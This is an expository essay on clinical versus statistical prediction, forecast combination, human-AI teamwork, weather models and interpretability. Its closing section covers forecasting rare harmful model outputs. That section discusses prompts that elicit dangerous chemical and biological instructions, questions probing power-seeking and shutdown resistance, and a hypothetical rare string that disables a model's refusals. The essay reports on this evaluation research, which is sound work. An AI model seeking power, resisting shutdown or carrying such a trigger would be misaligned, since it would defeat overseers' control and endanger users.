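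Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were choosing productive workers over loyal ones. Using data on hourly output for about a quarter of the hires, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers. A more serious weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an override. The result also doesn't rule out that a few well-chosen exceptions would help.

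### Sales forecasters

Sales forecasts avoid the problem of missing outcomes because a company soon finds out how much it sold, whether or not anyone changed the forecast. Researchers can therefore score both the computer's forecast and the adjusted one. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) did this in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, using data from four companies in pharmaceuticals, food, household products and retail. At each company, software produced a forecast for every product, and staff from departments such as marketing and production could change it at a meeting.

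A 2006 draft by Fildes and colleagues covered 66,068 forecasts, of which the companies had adjusted 19%. The retailer adjusted about one in ten of its forecasts, but the drug and household goods makers adjusted more than 60% and the food company adjusted 92%. Staff who adjust nine forecasts out of ten can't be doing so only for rare events like a broken leg.

Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and they more often moved the forecast the wrong way. Fildes and his colleagues see this as a sign of optimism. Office politics may also matter. In Fildes's earlier study of product managers at a multinational company, 92% of forecasters thought politics influenced their forecasts.

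The draft also reviews laboratory experiments on when adjustments work. People tended to improve a statistical forecast when they had reliable information about an event it didn't include, such as a coming sales promotion. Without such information, they often adjusted anyway because they saw patterns in random variation, which made the forecasts worse. In one experiment, people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed that these were costing them money.

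### Doctors and pretrial officers

Angelova and her colleagues cite three medical studies with mixed results. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that when doctors departed from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment didn't justify most of the departures. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors might know when a guideline doesn't apply to them, but this finding doesn't prove that they are right to depart from it. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions didn't make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the case.

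The officials who calculate risk scores for courts can often overrule them too. Riley (2024) studied this practice by interviewing 74 people involved in pretrial decisions and visiting eight jurisdictions. Interviews can show how officials use this power, but not how often they are right when they do.

The bail study offers a little evidence about overrides. Officers recommended overriding the algorithm, with a supervisor's approval, in about 8% of cases, nearly always to ask for detention. The aggravating factors they recorded helped predict misconduct, but that doesn't establish that the overrides were right, because a factor can raise the risk without raising it enough to justify detention. Officers and judges also get lopsided feedback, since they may hear about a crime after a release but never learn that a detention wasn't needed.

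### Finding the people who should overrule

Of the characteristics examined, only a background in law enforcement helped to identify the few judges who can improve on the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Years of experience, a law degree, political party and how often a judge overrode the algorithm didn't help.

A judge's own record is more useful. Judges who did well against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise. This suggests that the differences between judges reflect skill as well as luck. It fits with research on forecasting tournaments cited by Angelova and her colleagues, in which the best forecasters were better than others at separating signals from noise.

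Even so, there were about 600 cases per judge on average, generally too few to estimate reliably how any one judge compared with the algorithm. A court that tried to let only its best judges override the algorithm would therefore sometimes choose the wrong judges.

Angelova and her colleagues also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that skilled judges use, as Dawes and his colleagues recommended for clinicians. A court could do this without knowing exactly who its best judges are.

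## How much weight each forecast should get when two are combined

A formula's forecast and a person's can often be combined, whereas overruling the formula, or having a court ban overrides, discards one of them. Grove and Meehl's dental school, for example, could average the equation's and the committee's predictions of the applicant's grades before deciding on admission. Most bail judges predict less accurately than the algorithm, but their opinions may still deserve some weight.

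### The best weight for the weaker forecast

Suppose two people forecast the same quantity, such as a company's monthly sales, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard deviations of their errors, which show how large their errors typically are, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error (its standard deviation squared) is

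*w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*s*₁*s*₂.

This is smallest when

*w* = (*s*₂² − ρ*s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂).

The table applies the formula to a forecast with an error of 10 and a weaker one with an error of 14.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the weaker forecast | Combined error with the best weights | Combined error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
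| 0 | 34% | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.1 |

When the errors are unrelated, the weaker forecast gets about a third of the weight and reduces the error from 10 to 8.1. It helps because the errors are often in opposite directions. If one forecast is 10 too high and the other is 14 too low, the weighted average is only about 2 too high. Opposite errors become less common as the correlation, ρ, rises. The weaker forecast gets a positive weight only if ρ is below *s*₁/*s*₂, which here is 10/14, or about 0.71. Above that, the formula gives it a negative weight, but using a negative weight safely would require knowing ρ very precisely.

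Independence can therefore matter more than accuracy. Suppose the better forecaster, whose error is 10, can consult either a colleague or an outsider. The colleague's error is 11, but the colleague and the forecaster use the same data and methods, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The outsider's error is 20 and uncorrelated with the forecaster's. The colleague's forecast should get a weight of 4%, which leaves the combined error at almost 10. The outsider's should get 20%, which reduces the error to 8.9.

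Two forecasters' errors are seldom completely unrelated, because an event neither could foresee throws both off in the same direction. Suppose such events alone would produce an error of 8 in the example with errors of 10 and 14. Even if the forecasters make their other mistakes independently, their errors will have a correlation of 0.46. The best combination then has an error of 9.6, and no weighting of any number of forecasts could reduce it below 8. A second forecast is therefore of limited use for outcomes that depend heavily on luck, such as parole outcomes and school grades.

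### Putting the expert's rating into the formula

There are three common ways to combine a person's forecast with a formula's. A statistician can enter the person's rating in the formula as another cue, somebody can average the two forecasts, or the person can see the formula's output and adjust it.

If the rating goes into the formula, a regression on past cases sets its weight. That weight reflects only what the rating adds to the other cues, so a rating that mostly repeats the applicant's test scores will get a weight near zero.

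In a 1966 survey of 45 studies, the psychologist Jack Sawyer separated how evidence was collected from how it was combined. Researchers could collect evidence through clinical judgment (as in an interview), mechanically (as with a written test), or in both ways, and then combine it in their heads or by formula, which made six methods. Pederson (1974), in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, reports that formulas did at least as well as clinicians at combining the evidence, however it had been collected. Clinicians who had both kinds of evidence predicted less well than clinicians who had only the mechanical kind. Even when clinicians who had both kinds also received a mechanical prediction, they did worse than a formula that used both kinds of evidence.

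Holt, who had complained about unfair contests in the 1950s, objected to this survey too. He said it included formulas without cross-validation, studies too small to detect a difference, and judges whom Sawyer should not have called clinicians. These are serious flaws in a tally, but they don't explain why clinicians who had the formula's output failed to match a formula.

Research on choosing managers supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Pederson describes a 1969 study by Wollowick and McNamara of an assessment center, where candidates for management take tests and work through exercises. Test scores alone correlated at 0.45 with the candidates' later rise in responsibility. An equation that also included the exercises and ratings of personal characteristics reached 0.62, compared with 0.37 for an overall judgment. The researchers did not cross-validate the equation, so overfitting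 probably explains part of that gap. In a similar study by Moses, the statistical combination did only slightly better than the overall judgment, at 0.46 compared with 0.44.

Pederson ran his own comparison at a Canadian government assessment center, with two groups of 54 people. He found no significant difference between four of Sawyer's methods on any of five skills. But only three of the cross-validated correlations with later job performance differed significantly from zero, so the methods had little predictive success to compare.

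### Half model, half manager

Averaging doesn't require any past cases. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested it in five business forecasting situations by combining simple statistical models with managers' intuition. The combination beat both the model alone and the manager alone in all five. On average it accounted for 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement, which implies a rise from about 56% to about 65%. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule of thumb that gives the model and the manager 50% of the weight each.

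This result is compatible with Meehl's, since a manager who predicts less accurately than the model can still add accuracy when their forecasts are averaged. Averaging may also work particularly well in business, because a manager might know about a competitor's plans that the database leaves out, which would make the manager's errors less like the model's. Five situations are too few to show how often averaging works elsewhere.

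An equally weighted average can be less accurate than the better forecast alone when the other forecast is much weaker. In the table, this happens once the correlation between the forecasts' errors exceeds about 0.37. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the weaker forecast's error is less than about 1.7 times the stronger one's.

### People who work with AI

Most experiments on people and artificial intelligence (AI) test adjustment, in which the AI offers an answer and the person decides what to do with it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

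Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
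|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Anyone in the hotel experiment who accepted every answer the AI gave would have got 73% right on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits both rows. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

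A newer review finds the same pattern for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is more negative than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that combinations have become less successful.

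The second figure also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, the ones that included the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces it to −0.20. The review's authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread them.

Both reviews compare the combination with the better partner, which is a demanding standard because a manager may not know in advance which partner is better. The standard is also slightly too high, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. Even so, the combination's losses when the AI is stronger are too large to dismiss.

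Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than having the person check every answer. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways too, so this needs a direct test.

### Why adjusting often loses to a fixed average

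A person who adjusts a formula's forecast is choosing a weight, and may choose a different one each time. In the earlier example, where the forecasts have unrelated errors of 10 and 14, the weaker one should get 34% of the weight. Suppose the person is the weaker forecaster and gives their own opinion no weight in half the cases and 68% in the other half, for reasons unrelated to who is right. The average weight is correct, but the inconsistency cancels the whole benefit of combining, and the error is 10, the same as using the formula alone. If the person always gave their own opinion 80%, the error would be 11.4.

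*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles. People with an algorithm's help outperformed both the algorithm and unassisted people in only 16 of them. In many of the studies, people followed the advice in a noisy and biased way, which offset what they gained from the extra information.

Experts who have seen the formula's forecast may also move toward it by an unknown amount. If an expert moves halfway toward the formula's forecast before reporting a number, and a manager then averages the two, the expert's original opinion gets a weight of 25% instead of the intended 50%. It is safer to record the expert's forecast before showing them the formula's.

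A fixed average works poorly in a broken-leg case. If the equation gives the professor a 0.90 chance of going to the movies and a friend who has seen the cast gives him zero, the average is 0.45, which is absurdly high. Adjusting the equation's forecast can work better than averaging if people make large changes only in such cases.

Some professionals seem to adjust model forecasts well. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares forecasts from economic models before and after experts adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions. This may be partly because economists can learn of a strike or a tax change before it appears in the model's data.

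Designers can also change when people see advice. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants, with recommendations from one of several algorithms. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when unsure. People who used it made better decisions than unassisted people or any of the algorithms alone. The task was artificial, but the result shows that the usual losses aren't inevitable.

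### Too few results to estimate the weights

The formula for the best weights requires the typical size of each forecaster's errors and the correlation between the two sets of errors. Estimating these well takes far more than ten forecasts with known outcomes. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation in a sample of ten will usually fall between about −0.2 and 0.9. Suppose the two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, with typical sizes of 10 and 14. The weaker forecast should then get 34% of the weight, but an estimate based on ten results typically misses that figure by about 17 percentage points. The typical miss is still about five points after 100 results, which is more than a forecaster who makes one prediction a year will produce in a career.

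Equal weights are hard to beat because they avoid this estimation error, as Dawes found when combining cues. How many results it takes for estimated weights to do better on average depends on how similar the forecasters are. With errors of 10 and 14, it takes about ten. With errors of 10 and 11 and a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 85, and even perfect weights would reduce the error only from 9.10 with equal weights to 9.04. These calculations assume that both forecasters stay as accurate as they were, which is doubtful if the subject is changing quickly.

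When there is good reason to think one forecast is clearly better, a rough guess at the weights is usually enough. In the example with errors of 10 and 14, giving the better forecast 70% of the weight produces a combined error of 8.2 if the errors are unrelated and 9.8 if their correlation is 0.5. The best possible weights would give 8.1 and 9.7.

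## Weak theories in psychology and detailed knowledge of neural networks

A forecaster with no past results to learn from may still have a theory to predict from. Meehl argued in 1957 that physicists could predict the first atomic explosion because they had a rigorous theory and exact knowledge of the system's state, while clinicians have neither.

A forecaster needs both a theory and detailed knowledge of the particular case. We can't use the laws of motion to predict where a ball will land unless we know its initial speed and direction. Similarly, a psychologist with a perfect scan of a patient's brain couldn't use it to predict the patient's behavior without a theory of how the brain produces behavior.

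### Theories that fade away

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) tried to explain why so many theories in "soft" psychology were weak. Soft psychology includes the study of personality, social behavior and psychotherapy. Researchers in these areas take up a theory with enthusiasm, get conflicting results, make excuses for the failures and eventually lose interest, whereas researchers in physics or genetics usually either accept a theory or refute it.

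When Meehl was a student, the journals were full of articles on "level of aspiration", which psychologists hoped would explain everything from mental illness to politics. By the 1970s the textbooks barely mentioned it, although nobody had refuted it. Research on "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals, also made little progress. A reviewer of 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that psychologists still didn't know how groups and individuals compared in real life.

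Some of psychology's difficulty with prediction comes from its subject. By Meehl's figures, when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other develops it only a little over half the time, and researchers who looked for systematic differences between such twins found very little. Meehl suspected that luck decides many of these cases, through events such as whether a girlfriend agrees to go out one evening or whether a patient who fears going blind gets along with the eye doctor. Hardly anyone records such events, so even a psychologist with a perfect theory would know too little about the patient's history to apply it.

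Meehl also blamed psychologists' usual statistical test, which checks only whether two groups differ. School achievement, for example, depends on many factors, and two groups would have exactly the same average only if they matched on every factor or the differences canceled out. Meehl thought this never happens in soft psychology, so a researcher with enough subjects and reasonably reliable measures would always find a difference. A theory that predicts only which group will score higher therefore has about an even chance of passing, even if nothing in it is true.

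Reviewers made matters worse by counting how many tests a theory had passed and calling it fairly well supported if it passed seven out of ten. But a worthless theory with an even chance of passing each test would pass at least seven about 17% of the time. Meehl added that the three failures should count far more heavily than the seven successes.

More precise research makes this problem worse in soft psychology. A bigger sample usually makes a theory's test easier to pass, because the researcher becomes more likely to find some difference. In physics, better instruments make the test harder to pass, because the predicted number has to agree with a more exact measurement.

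### What a risky prediction looks like

Meehl uses an imaginary theory of the weather to show how more precise predictions test a theory more severely. If the theory predicts that it will rain at some time in April, or that it will rain more in April than in May, nobody will be impressed when the forecast comes true. A correct forecast of rain on exactly seven days in April might interest people a little. Predicting which seven days would be a severe test, since there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of 30. (Rainy days tend to cluster, so a good guesser would have a better chance than this number suggests.) Correctly predicting the number of inches on each day would be even more impressive.

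He tried to meet this standard with his own theory of schizophrenia. He conjectured that a single dominant gene produces a personality type that is necessary for developing the illness, so about half of the parents of people with schizophrenia should have that type. Suppose a psychological test flags 70% of people who have the type and 10% of people who don't. The theory then predicts that the test will flag 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 40%, of the parents, so a result of 20% would count against it.

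A failed prediction would not necessarily refute the theory, though, because the test might be less accurate than Meehl assumed, or some of the diagnoses might be wrong. He admitted that he would count a success in the theory's favor without necessarily abandoning the theory after a failure, and that this looks like cheating. He argued that the errors of a false theory and a badly calibrated test are unlikely to cancel out and produce exactly the right number. This defense is reasonable for a precise prediction, but not for one that gives only a direction, because two errors can easily combine to give the right direction.

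Meehl attributed the power of physics to its combination of rich mathematics and accurate instruments, which is close to the two requirements he set out in 1957. He didn't require a theory to predict exact numbers, because predicting the order of several results or the shape of a curve also puts it at real risk of being wrong.

### Physics and AI in record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting offers a test of whether theory helps outside past experience. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison used 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records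 and 53,345 wind records from 2020. Each record was a reading at one place and time that was more extreme than any there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all of the year's weather, but HRES did better on the records at almost every forecasting range. The AI models fell further short the more a reading exceeded the old record.

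Zhang and colleagues concluded that physical principles allow a model to extrapolate and that AI models lack this ability. Other researchers challenged that interpretation within six months. Developers usually train such AI models to minimize squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES forecasts one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. A forecast of 38°C has the smallest expected squared error. A model that always forecasts 40°C has twice the squared error on average, but it looks perfect if we check only the days that broke the record.

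Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much this matters. It found that HRES tends to score better when researchers count only the extremes that occurred, while the AI models generally do better on scores that also penalize false alarms. The AI models miss more extremes, and HRES gives more false alarms.

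Newer AI systems avoid part of the problem by producing many forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these systems with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI systems. The AI systems' three-day lead in Brier score shrank to 10% and 7% against weather station readings, and it sometimes disappeared against another standard reconstruction of the weather.

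Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond the record* that AI systems were ahead on heat and cold records at almost every range. As the threshold moved further beyond the old record, their lead grew for heat but shrank for wind.

So it remains unclear whether theory or learned patterns predict better, even in conditions outside past experience. Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that AI models extrapolate badly, but if so, this has not yet made the models' forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based system. Weather forecasting also shows why Meehl asked for exact knowledge of the system's state as well as good theory. Atmospheric physics is far better than any theory of personality, but forecasters know the starting state only approximately, and small errors in it grow.

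### A neural network that researchers have explained

A neural network's state is easy to measure. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can read every one of them, record each intermediate result as the network runs, copy the network exactly, and repeat an experiment with a single change. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the weights. Meehl could not copy a patient like Jones to test how he would respond to a different therapist.

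Researchers also have something close to a complete theory of one small case. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 112, 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

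The network does this sum by rotating around a circle. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the calculation in three steps, to which we can add the numbers for 100 + 30:

1. The network turns each input into an angle. If the 113 numbers sit evenly around a circle, each step is about 3.19°, so 100 becomes 318.6° and 30 becomes 95.6°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
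2. It adds the angles using trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The sum is 414.2°, which points in the same direction as 54.2°.
3. For each possible answer, it rotates back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of what is left. The angle for 17 is 54.2°, so nothing is left, and 17 gets the highest possible score, which is 1.

One circle isn't enough, because 18 scores 0.998 and is almost impossible to tell from 17. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies, where each number moves further around the circle. The table shows the scores for four possible answers at three frequencies chosen for illustration.

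| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 30 | Frequency 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 18 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.94 | −0.03 |
| 21 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 2.03 |
| 66 | −0.91 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.33 |

Each wrong answer scores well at one or two frequencies, but only the correct answer gets the highest score at all of them. This explanation makes risky predictions. For example, deleting a frequency should damage the network's answers if the network uses it, and do little harm otherwise. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by examining the weights and intermediate results, and by deleting frequencies in this way.

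Nanda and colleagues also used the rotation algorithm to explain a jump in performance. These networks first memorize their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to get new sums right, which researchers call grokking. Until then, accuracy on new sums stays flat and gives no sign of the coming jump. But when they measured the algorithm itself, they found that it had grown gradually in the weights before accuracy rose.

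This is a good example of how mechanistic knowledge, meaning knowledge of the parts and causal steps that produce behavior, can reveal something that a trend line misses. But the researchers devised their measures after reverse-engineering a trained network, so they already knew which algorithm to look for. They could use the same measures to forecast the jump in another network of this kind, but somebody watching a network learn an unfamiliar task wouldn't know what to measure.

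### Why the explanation doesn't carry over

Small changes in training can produce a different mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which networks learned different circuits for the same addition task when researchers changed the training settings. One alternative to the rotation method, or "clock", is called "pizza", and a single network can contain more than one algorithm.

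Generalizing to related tasks has also proved difficult. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed extending the rotation method to other operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. Researchers later analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, which the 2025 review counts as a refutation. The paper containing that review argues that networks doing modular addition share an algorithm at a more abstract level, so a general theory of this one task may still be possible.

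Researchers took longer to explain how networks do modular multiplication, even though they had every weight of those networks too. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had been using a mathematical tool suited to addition, which made the multiplication networks appear to use all the frequencies at once. A tool designed for multiplication revealed a simple pattern. The networks turn multiplication into addition by working with exponents. For instance, if we keep only remainders after dividing by 7, 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, just as 12 does.

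Researchers therefore knew the exact state of these networks for years before they had a good theory of them, even though a child could learn the task. A large language model does a vast number of tasks, and nobody can write most of them down as formulas.

### What researchers can read in a large model

Researchers can explain only fragments of how large models work. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers affects the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts.

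The researchers can use these averages to translate the model's internal state partway through a new prompt into a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The researchers can also remove one of these representations to test whether it affects the model's behavior, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

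Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single token (a word or part of a word). Most of the features the model represents lie outside the part of its internal state that the lens picks out. Suppressing that part impairs the model's complex reasoning, but the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, so much of its computation must happen elsewhere.

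The lens provides much weaker knowledge than the explanation of modular addition, which lets researchers follow the calculation from the inputs to the answer. The lens shows which words a state tends to lead to on average, but not how the model arrived at that state or what it will do next in a particular case. This partial knowledge may still help predict a model's behavior, but only experiments can establish how much.

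### Which systems meet Meehl's requirements

| System | Exact knowledge of its state | Rigorous theory of its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The first atomic bomb | Yes | Yes |
| A patient such as Jones | No | No |
| The weather | Approximate | Yes, though models simplify it |
| A small network that does modular addition | Yes | Nearly complete, for networks that use the known algorithm |
| An existing large language model | Yes, for people who have its weights | Fragments |
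| A language model that nobody has trained yet | No | No |

People who have a large model's weights know far more about the model than Meehl's clinicians knew about their patients, but their theories for predicting behavior from that knowledge are only slightly better. They can make up for some of the missing theory by running a copy of the model to see how it responds to a given prompt, although this doesn't help with situations they haven't thought to test.

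A model that doesn't exist yet has no weights to read and can't be run. Its developers may know the design, the training data and how much computing power they will use, much as the physicists knew the design of the bomb before they detonated it. But to forecast the model's abilities from its workings, they would also need a law for predicting which circuits the training will produce and what those circuits will enable the model to do. No such established law appears to exist, and the addition networks suggest that one will be hard to find, since changing the training settings was enough to produce a different circuit for the same sum.

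## Predicting what a particular AI model will do

There are two kinds of evidence about what a trained model will do. Anyone who can use the model can send it thousands of test prompts and count how often it responds in a given way, much as Burgess counted parole violations. People who have its weights can also study the internal states that produce its responses.

Comparing these two kinds of evidence is the closest AI research comes to Meehl's comparison, but Meehl asked how best to combine evidence, whereas most of the experiments below use a fixed procedure for both kinds and vary only the data. A forecast from a model's internals can therefore be as mechanical as a parole table. Human judgment plays a large part only in the audits, where people investigate a model and decide whether something is wrong with it.

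### Ordinary prompts

Developers can estimate how often a model fails on prompts like those they have already tried by counting its failures. If the model is right 90% of the time, its score on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts will usually be within two percentage points of 90%, and calculating this requires no theory of the network. Broken-leg exceptions are unlikely to matter here, because anything that often makes the model fail on ordinary prompts will already have lowered its score.

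It is harder to predict which answers will be wrong. One clue is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with predictors that use the internal states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. One of these predictors was a probe, a simple equation that predicts a label from numbers inside a network. The researchers trained it on answers already marked right or wrong so that it could predict when Llama would fail.

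On familiar prompts, a probe of the model's state at the end of the prompt had a larger area under the curve than the best confidence score on three of five tasks. Its largest lead was 0.94 to 0.68, on an instruction-following task. The confidence score did better, by 0.94 to 0.82, when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, and the two did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions.

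A model's internal states can therefore improve predictions even on familiar kinds of questions. But the probe, unlike the confidence scores, was trained on labelled mistakes. A predictor trained on the text of the questions and answers would be a fairer baseline, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

### Behavior too rare to show up in a test

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million prompts will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000, but it may fail every day if it handles millions of prompts daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Their method has four steps:

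1. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behavior. They calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or estimate it by collecting many replies to the same prompt. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.
2. They pick out the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.
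3. They plot −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. For many distributions, the far end of this plot is nearly straight, so they fit a line to the ten points.
4. They extend the line to the number of prompts the model will receive in use.

If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, the straight line means that

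−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* · *n*⁻ᵏ,

where *c* and *k* come from the fit. An imaginary example shows how this works:

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| One in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The power of ten falls by a third between the two measured rows, from six to four. Under the formula, it shrinks by a third with each further row, to 2.67 and then 1.78. None of the 1,000 test prompts would be likely to produce a bad reply on a single try, but the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce one about once in 60 tries.

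Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast what would happen with tens or hundreds of thousands. They compared fitting a line to the top ten transformed probabilities with fitting a bell curve to those of all the test prompts. The table gives average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors.

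| What they forecast | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Off by a factor of 50 | Off by a factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 test prompts | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 320 |

The average error was a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, so the method usually works fairly well but sometimes fails badly. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

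Most of these tests counted only one particular harmful sentence as a bad reply. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a telltale word, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The researchers also looked at multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, and varied the standing instructions that tell it what kind of assistant to be. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05 for the extreme value method and 0.12 for the bell curve. On questions where no test had pushed the probability above one half, the ones a developer most needs to forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

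The evidence on rare behavior covers only statistical methods, since Jones and colleagues compared one statistical method with another. They also assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, but real users change their prompts when they learn what works. Their forecasts never covered more than about a thousand times as many prompts as the test.

An internal finding could work like a broken leg if the danger isn't part of a smooth tail. Suppose researchers discovered that a string of characters found in one prompt in a billion switches off a model's refusals. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the string, and extending the line through the ten riskiest prompts wouldn't reveal it. The researchers could confirm the discovery by typing the string.

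### Unfamiliar inputs

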